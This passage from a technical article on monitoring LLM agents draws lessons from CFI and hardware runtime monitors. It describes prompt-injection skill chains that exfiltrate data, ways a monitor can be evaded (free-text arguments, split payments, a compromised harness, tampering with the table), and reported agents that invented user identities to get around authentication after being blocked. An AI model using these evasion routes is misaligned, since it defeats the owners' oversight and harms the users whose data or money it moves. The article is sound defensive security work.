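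To test the chains, the researchers placed an attacker's text where the first skill would read it and gave the agent an ordinary task. They counted a chain as successful if the agent ran the dangerous skill at the end of it within two attempts. Across three agent frameworks and three models, an average of 79.2% of the chains succeeded. In 84 of the 612 chains, a separate commercial scanner had rated every skill safe. These are the clearest cases of danger that comes only from combining skills, since the scanner had flagged at least one skill in 522 of the others.

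In one demonstration, an agent had a skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. An attacker had sent a phishing message asking for the emails about an audit, and the agent sent the attacker contract amounts and supplier names. The message named the sending skill because the attacker knew which skills were installed. An outsider might not know this.

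The analysis can run before the agent is deployed. It took 98 seconds for 1,062 popular skills, excluding the time to summarise the skills and the final review by a language model. A circuit could store the resulting list of dangerous pairs as zeros in a transition table. But a zero that blocks sending an email right after reading one would also stop the agent from answering its mail, and the agent could get around it by taking another action in between.

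To cover longer chains, the monitor could keep two bits, one for "has read private data" and one for "has read untrusted text", and refuse outside messages once both are 1. Combined with the payment monitor, this makes 56 × 4 = 224 states, fewer than DExIE's largest state machine had. This rule would have stopped the theft in the demonstration, but it would also cause many false refusals, as the single label for a whole conversation did in the FIDES tests. Li and colleagues suggest not giving the agent the skills in a dangerous chain at the same time, which avoids these refusals when no task needs them together.

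### Why a 99% score can mean little

CFI developers have often reported average indirect-target reduction, the average share of a computed jump's possible destinations that the defence removes. If a program has *S* possible destinations and CFI leaves an average of *T* for each computed jump, the score is 1 − *T*/*S*.

In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a program with 10 MB of executable code scores 99%, which still leaves about 100,000 destinations, and an attack may need only a handful. Because the score is an average, it can also be high even if a single jump has far too many destinations, and a harmless destination counts the same as one that starts another program.

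The transition table for the invoice agent can produce an equally misleading score. It forbids 32 of its 42 steps, or 76%. If the owner adds ten tools and never permits any of them, the table grows to 17 rows and 16 columns and forbids 262 of 272 steps, or 96%. The score rises even though an attacker can do exactly what was possible before.

Carlini and colleagues propose a basic exploitation test in place of a score. The evaluator writes a very small program that uses common libraries and contains a realistic flaw, protects it with the defence, chooses an attacker's goal and tries to reach it. A defence that fails on this program will also fail on larger ones, which contain more code an attacker can use. Passing proves little, because the test is meant only to expose clearly broken defences. The researchers tested a coarse form of CFI that had scored 99.06%. It still left 19,611 possible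 destinations, and they reached every goal they had set, including running arbitrary code, using five short pieces of existing code.

### An acceptance test for an agent monitor

An equivalent test for an agent needs a small agent with realistic tools. At least one tool should read text from strangers, one should read private data, one should make a costly change and one should send messages outside. The invoice agent qualifies, with a simulated bank and mail server in place of the real ones. The test then has five steps:

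1. Write down the attacker's goals, such as moving money to an account the company does not owe, or getting the bank balance to an outsider.
2. Replace the model with a script that the tester controls. This assumes that the attacker has already hijacked the model, so the result does not depend on how well a particular model resists planted text. The script must not be able to write approvals or provenance labels.
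3. Try to reach each goal with a forbidden step, with permitted steps in an illegitimate sequence, with a legitimate sequence and false arguments, and with a combination of harmless tools.
4. Look for success in the simulated bank and mail server, not in the list of requested calls. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo counted some attacks as successful although the policy had blocked the call.
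5. Put the model back and run legitimate tasks that nobody used to design the monitor, including long and unusual ones. Otherwise a monitor that refuses everything would pass.

The monitor fails if the script reaches any goal, even if it blocks every other attempt. The owner should set the acceptable rate of false refusals before the test. The table shows the attack steps for two versions of the invoice monitor. The second version adds the stored approvals and the supplier list.

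| Attempt | Transition table and counter | With stored approvals and supplier list |
|---|---|---|
| Pay immediately after reading the invoice | Refused | Refused |
| Make two payments after one approval | Refused | Refused |
| Pay €50,000 after an approval for €50 | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay a forged invoice that the approver did not question | Allowed | Refused |
| Put the bank balance in the confirmation email to a supplier | Allowed | Allowed |

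Both versions fail, the second because one argument accepts free text. Confidentiality labels could stop the last attempt if the harness tracked the balance correctly. It would be simpler to replace the email tool with one that inserts the date and amount of the approved payment into a fixed template, so that the script can't include the balance.

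## Connecting the monitor in hardware and choosing what happens after a refusal

The invoice monitor, with its table, stored approvals and supplier list, could run as ordinary software. Designers moved program monitors into hardware for speed and isolation. A language agent takes seconds to choose an action, so the speed of hardware matters little for its monitor, and the main benefit is isolation.

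### Isolation from the agent's computer

A check inside the harness may stop working without anyone noticing if an attacker exploits a flaw in the harness or an agent with a shell edits the harness's files. *Governed MCP* (2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach tools only through functions that the kernel provides, so every call with a side effect passes through the kernel's gateway. An attacker would have to break the kernel, which is harder than changing the harness, but most kernels are large programs that also have flaws.

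Separate hardware removes this dependence on the kernel. *SADRA* (2026), which is about data centres, not AI agents, puts access checks in programmable network cards. The host computer can send requests to the card but cannot change its rules or bypass its checks. Each check takes a bounded time, however busy the host is. A similar card could sit between an agent's computer and the tools the agent uses.

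A second ordinary computer that runs only the monitor would provide much of the same isolation as a dedicated circuit and be easier to build and update. But a dedicated circuit contains less code for an attacker to exploit, and if its designer leaves out remote updates, nobody can alter it over the network.

A controller that balances or steers a machine may need both benefits of hardware. The controller can issue hundreds of commands a second, and checking a command too late may be as bad as not checking it.

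### Memory for 50 actions

The invoice agent's table has 42 bits, but a general office agent might have 50 actions and need a larger table. If the monitor stores only the last action, the table needs 51 rows (one for each action and one for the start) and 50 columns. If it stores the last two, the table also needs a row for every ordered pair, which makes 1 + 50 + 50² = 2,551 rows.

| Actions remembered | Rows | Bits | Memory |
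|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,550 | 319 bytes |
| 2 | 2,551 | 127,550 | About 16 kB |
| 3 | 127,551 | 6,377,550 | About 800 kB |
| 4 | 6,377,551 | 318,877,550 | About 40 MB |

Storing even 800 kB in a separate memory chip is cheap. Filling the table is harder, because nobody can review six million entries and recorded runs would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Storing more actions also doesn't solve the payment problem. If an agent reads five files between an approval and a payment, a monitor that stores only the last three actions no longer has a record of the approval. The three-bit counter keeps that record for the whole run. A smaller design therefore combines the 2,550-bit table with the counter and the two flags for private data and untrusted text. It needs 11 bits of working memory, with six for the last action, three for the counter and two for the flags.

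### Existing hardware monitors

No published system seems to check the order of a language agent's actions in dedicated hardware. The nearest design, in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), uses a policy gate that allows or denies each job an agent tries to start on a shared supercomputer. In tests with a real model, the gate denied all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and none of the 108 legitimate ones.

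This design uses a physical device that must stay connected while the job runs. When the researchers removed it, every process that relied on it stopped. In a timed test with a file in place of the device, an agent's simulation stopped within 58 milliseconds of the reported removal. The device is therefore an off switch and does not judge actions. Every wrong result the agents reported came from a launch the policy had allowed.

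*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a hardware monitor for a learned controller simpler than an AI agent, an image classifier that might open a door or trigger an alarm based on what a camera sees. They built the monitor on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. Their test model sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 84% of the time.

TERMon checks eight features for each image. Two describe the image itself, three describe activity inside the model, and three describe how confident the model is in its answer. Before deployment, software measures these features on 50,000 clean images and sets a normal range for each feature in each class. The ranges are wide enough that only about 1% of clean images should fall outside at least one. During operation, the monitor flags an image if any feature falls outside its range for the class the model predicted.

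The circuit does these range checks by comparing bits. For each feature, it stores the lower and upper limits for the ten classes as 20 thresholds in ascending order. Comparing the feature with all 20 produces a row of ones followed by zeros, and the rows for the eight features total 160 bits. Each class has a stored 160-bit pattern that marks every position as "must be 1", "must be 0" or "either", and the circuit compares the bits with all ten patterns at once. A decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the circuit's top speed. The thresholds and patterns occupy 5,760 bits, so the table for 50 actions would need less than half as much.

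To test TERMon, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the model's trained weights. They produced 18 damaged versions with 32-bit weights. Eight were as accurate as the undamaged model, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their images, the same as for the undamaged model. The other ten lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their images.

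Damaged weights affect every later image, so the monitor can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. The prototype requires two flags in the last three images. If each image is flagged independently with probability *p*, the probability of an alarm in a given group of three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. Even for the harmful version with the fewest flags, the chance of an alarm within 12 images is at least 99%. For an undamaged model, the probability is about 0.0003 per group, so with a camera that takes ten images a second, the monitor would still raise a false alarm every few minutes. Requiring four flags in six images would reduce this to about one false alarm in 11 days, and would still catch the same harmful version within 12 images 93.6% of the time.

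TERMon mostly failed on unfamiliar and adversarial images, which the monitor often has only one chance to catch. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 13.6% of images from a different collection. Of the adversarial images that had fooled the model, it flagged 16.1% of those made by one method and 1.3% of those made by another, even though the attacker did not try to evade the monitor.

The small circuit did not cause the low detection rate, since it made the same decisions as an exact range check in software. Giving a separate software detector 232 measurements instead of eight raised its detection of unfamiliar images only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Because the ranges are learned, a flag is evidence of unusual behaviour, whereas a mismatch in CFI is a definite violation.

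The prototype's isolation is also incomplete. The classifier runs in software on a processor next to the circuit. That software calculates the eight features, and the circuit has to accept whatever values it receives. Sateesan and Dushku exclude tampering with the features from their threat model, but an attacker who controlled the software could send the circuit normal values for every image.

A monitor can make more definite checks when someone can write down what the controller should do. Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues built FPGA monitors for an emergency-braking controller in a simulated car in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020). The controller was conventional software, not a trained model. A data monitor raised an alarm if the measured relative speed changed by more than 1 metre per second between samples a tenth of a second apart.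 A functional monitor checked that the controller moved to the second stage of braking when the time to collision fell below the time that stage needed to stop the car.

Each monitor detected an attack that the other missed. When the researchers falsified the speed twice, the data monitor flagged both changes, but the functional monitor missed them because the controller was responding correctly to the numbers it received. When they kept the brakes in the first stage, only the functional monitor raised an alarm. The car still crashed because the monitors could not apply the brakes.

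A rule used less than 2% of a small FPGA, so one FPGA could hold many rules. But an attacker could change the speed reading by just under the limit at each sample, shifting it by almost 10 metres per second in one second without triggering the data monitor's alarm.

### From the model's reply to the bank

Suppose the invoice monitor is a circuit on a card between the agent's computer and the bank. The model writes a tool call as text, the harness parses it into a tool name and arguments, and the payment tool turns these into a message to the bank. The monitor needs an action number, an account and an amount. If the harness supplies these separately from the message, a compromised harness can report a balance request to the monitor while sending the bank a payment.

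The monitor should therefore read the message itself. Text formats make this risky because two programs may read the same text differently. If a message gives the amount twice, first as €50 and then as €50,000, the monitor might check the first while the bank uses the second. A fixed format with one byte for the action, 34 for the account and eight for the amount avoids this ambiguity. The monitor can then write the bank's message from its own checked copy, as the CFI check jumps to the address it has copied into a register.

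Encryption creates another difficulty, because a circuit on the cable cannot read an encrypted message without the key. If the monitor holds the only key, it can read and write the messages, and the agent can reach the bank only through the monitor. Companies already keep keys in tamper-resistant devices that sign data on request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) applies this to agents. The agent never holds the key, so planted text cannot make the agent reveal it. But such a device signs any request that arrives through a valid session, even if a planted instruction caused it. The device with the key must therefore either perform the check itself or accept requests only from the monitor.

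Anyone who can change the table controls the monitor. TERMon receives its thresholds and patterns through the same interface as its features, and the TERMon paper leaves protecting the thresholds to future work. A safer circuit would load only a table that the owner had signed, with a version number so that an attacker couldn't restore an old one. It could also require someone to press a switch on the device before it loads a new table.

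Locking the table's loading route between policy updates is practical if the table rarely changes. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn an airline's written policy into ten rules, which takes 40 model calls for each version of the policy. Ordinary software then applies the rules to every tool call without a model. CaMeL would need a new table for every task, so the route could not stay locked.

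An action may also change after the monitor has checked it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a malicious skill could overwrite a helper script or change the list of folders the computer searches for programs, so that the name of a trusted tool starts a different program. To prevent such substitutions, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends accepting tool servers only from an internal registry, verifying the signature on their software, and storing a hash of each tool's description when the owner approves it.

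These measures confirm that the tool is the approved one, but not that it works correctly. Wu and colleagues assume that the deployment provides both faithful execution and complete mediation. The card can guarantee which message it sends, but the owner still relies on the bank to carry it out.

### Signed authorisations

With a signed authorisation, a monitor can verify a step even if it does not trust the computer that delivered it. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, have a member of staff sign a whole workflow before the agent starts. Each step has a template, which names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and sets limits on others. The signer's software links the templates together, starting with the last. If T(1) to T(*k*) are the templates, H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ joins two pieces of data, the signed stream consists of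 these blocks:

```
B(k) = T(k) ‖ 0
B(i) = T(i) ‖ H(B(i+1))     for i = k−1, ..., 1
head = H(B(1)) ‖ k ‖ signature
```

The signature covers the first hash and the length *k*. T(1) only describes the task, and the later templates authorise actions.

The monitor verifies the signature on the head and stores H(B(1)) as the expected hash. When a block arrives, the monitor hashes it and compares the result with the expected hash. If they match, it releases the block's template and allows a tool call only if the call satisfies that template. After the call, the monitor replaces the expected hash with the one inside the block. Nobody can alter, remove or reorder a block without causing a mismatch, so a single signature protects the whole workflow.

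This stream is like a control-flow graph with only one path. It would suit a circuit because the monitor needs to store only a 32-byte hash, the current template and its place in the stream, however many steps the workflow has. The prototype is a Python program, but it can pass cryptographic operations to hardware.

Weng and colleagues call their guarantee runtime control-flow integrity. Let *L* be the set of actions that satisfy at least one released template. For any attacker with realistic computing power and any action *a*:

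```
Pr[the gate allows a, and a is not in L] ≤ negl(λ)
```

λ is a security parameter that sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) is a probability that becomes negligible as λ grows. The proof covers the ways an attacker could get an unauthorised action through. The attacker would have to forge the signature to create a new stream, or find two different blocks with the same hash to change an existing one. Text outside the signed stream cannot release a template, so it cannot authorise anything.

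The theorem therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The signature scheme and the hash function are secure.
- The signing key stays under the control of staff.
- All untrusted text is outside the signed stream.
- The gate is isolated and checks the templates correctly.

If an employee copies an attacker's account number into a template and signs it, the theorem does not prevent the payment. The signature alone also does not stop someone from submitting the same stream twice, because the signed head contains only a hash and a length, so the second submission looks identical to the first. The monitor needs a record of the streams it has accepted, or each stream needs a unique number.

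Wu and colleagues address repetition with single-use permissions. Each permission ends as used, expired or revoked, and nobody can reactivate it afterward. A policy change also invalidates it. In 100 trials with simultaneous attempts to use and revoke a permission, every permission ended in a valid final state.

Wu and colleagues also require the final check, the use of the permission and the effect to happen as one indivisible step. This is feasible if the effect is a change in a database that the monitor shares, but much harder if an outside bank has to make a payment. If the connection fails just after the monitor marks a permission as used, the monitor cannot determine whether the bank made the payment, and retrying could pay the supplier twice. One solution is to give each payment a number and have the bank ignore duplicates.

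In tests on AgentDojo tasks, the system by Weng and colleagues reduced successful attacks to zero with three of four models. With the fourth, 8.3% of attacks counted as successful because the agent mentioned a certain hotel in its text, which the gate does not control. Another test contained 85 cases in which planted text contained instructions to call the right tool with the wrong arguments. None of these attacks succeeded with the defence, compared with 9.4% to 100% without it, depending on the model. This result follows from the design, since the researchers had signed the correct arguments beforehand.

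On 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the agent fully completed four with the defence and five without it. The design excludes open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, because nobody can write and sign their steps in advance.

### Fallback control for machines

An operating system can kill a program that breaks CFI, but a moving vehicle still needs steering and braking after its monitor rejects a command. Caulfield and colleagues faced a similar problem with a syringe pump and solved it by ending only the hijacked task. That does not work if the rejected component controls the motor, and in that case something else has to take over.

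In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller is ready to replace a more capable but untrusted one, and a safety monitor selects which one controls the machine. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied this architecture to neural networks in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They used a hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath both operating systems, to divide one chip between two isolated systems. The larger system runs Linux and the neural network. The smaller one runs the safety monitor and the fallback controller. It receives the neural network's commands as suggestions, and only it can drive the motors.

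Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor must keep balanced upright. The controller issues a command every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. The monitor receives the pendulum's state *x*, which consists of two angles and their speeds, and calculates an instability index:

```
index = xᵀ P x
```

*P* is a table of 16 numbers that the researchers calculated in advance. An index below 1 means that, according to their model of the pendulum, the fallback controller can still restore the pendulum's balance. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. To prevent rapid switching, it returns control to the neural network only when the index falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. When the researchers pushed the pendulum in a test, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback controller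 restored its balance.

The calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds in software, so the pendulum did not need a special circuit for speed. The monitor's timing still had to be predictable. The slowest measured exchange with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor ran on its own processor core and operating system, so delays in Linux could not delay it.

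The monitor checks the pendulum's state, not the network's command, so a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require predicting the next state first. They left out this prediction because time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

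The second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor and measured its surroundings with a laser every 100 milliseconds. As the rover approached an obstacle, the fallback controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the rover got closer still, the controller stopped it, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. The researchers also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The speed limits slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course safely.

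These responses have to begin while there is still room to brake. At its maximum speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover travels 30 centimetres between measurements. Wider safety zones would give it more room but cause more false stops. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide.

A list of permitted commands could not replace this monitor, since the same speed is safe in an empty corridor and dangerous near a wall. The two systems share a chip, so their isolation depends on the hypervisor. The hypervisor's protections include CFI, which prevents some attacks on it. Separate chips would reduce this dependence but add size, weight and power consumption. A drone would need a different fallback from the rover's, since it cannot safely stop its motors in the air.

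### Responses for software agents

A software agent can usually wait without immediate harm, so its monitor has more options. The monitor can halt the run, refer the action to a person, or return an error and let the model continue.

Halting is the safest response to a hijacked agent, but it means that every false refusal ends the run. Halting also does not reverse completed actions. If the agent is halted after making a payment but before sending the confirmation email, the supplier is not told about the payment. An agent halted halfway through a database update may leave inconsistent records.

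Halting a run is also different from blocking an action. If an operator's halt order takes up to 30 seconds to stop a model's output, an agent that makes one tool call a second could make 30 more calls before it stops. The halt limits how long a misbehaving model can continue, but to prevent a particular payment, a monitor must hold that payment before it reaches the bank.

Referring an action to a person avoids ending the run, but it takes time and depends on that person's attention. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which covers agents that manage large computer systems, suggests pairing every "act" tool with a "propose" tool. An agent that may not shut down a service can propose the shutdown instead. If someone accepts the proposal, separate software applies it and keeps a history so that staff can undo it. The invoice agent could likewise queue a questionable payment for review and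 continue with the other invoices. A payment is harder to undo than a configuration change, so the reviewer has to check it more carefully.

Returning an error is the least disruptive option. *LoopHIL* (2026) does this for an agent that tests radio equipment. When a tool refuses a command, the agent receives a structured error and can choose another command. The agent's scripts run in a sandbox with no connection to the equipment, so the agent cannot use them to get around the refusal.

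A refusal can help an agent complete its task, as Kamath and colleagues found with customer-service agents. One reason, according to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), is that some forbidden actions would have silently corrupted the records that the task depended on. Blocking them left the agent able to finish correctly.

But the model may look for another unsafe way to reach the same result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, reports that systems have intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, while agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After being blocked, models found other unsafe paths, and they also invented user identities to get past authentication checks. Returning an error is therefore useful when the model has made a correctable mistake and the monitor covers the other routes, but risky when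 the model is pursuing a forbidden goal and the rules have gaps.

Small gaps in a monitor matter more when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of the ways a hijacked agent might try to leak a document, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the monitor halts the agent after three refusals, which requires only a two-bit counter, the chance falls to about 6%.

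The wording of the error matters too. "Payments above €1,000 are forbidden" helps an honest agent, but a hijacked one could respond by splitting a €3,000 payment into several smaller ones. A limit on the total paid during a run would block this, as would stored approvals that fix the amount of each payment.

The owner can choose a different response for each kind of refusal. For the invoice agent, a reasonable set might be:

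| Refused action | Response |
|---|---|
| Payment without an approval | Return an error, so that the agent can ask for approval |
| Email to a supplier about an illegible invoice | Hold the email for a person to review |
| Payment to an account that is not on the supplier list | Refer it to the person who maintains the list, over a channel the agent cannot use |
| Third refused action in one run | Halt the run, cancel unused approvals and alert a person |

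The last response needs a procedure for unfinished work. Someone has to compare the monitor's log with the bank's records, send any missing confirmations and decide which invoices still need payment. Restarting the agent from the beginning could make it request payments the bank has already made.
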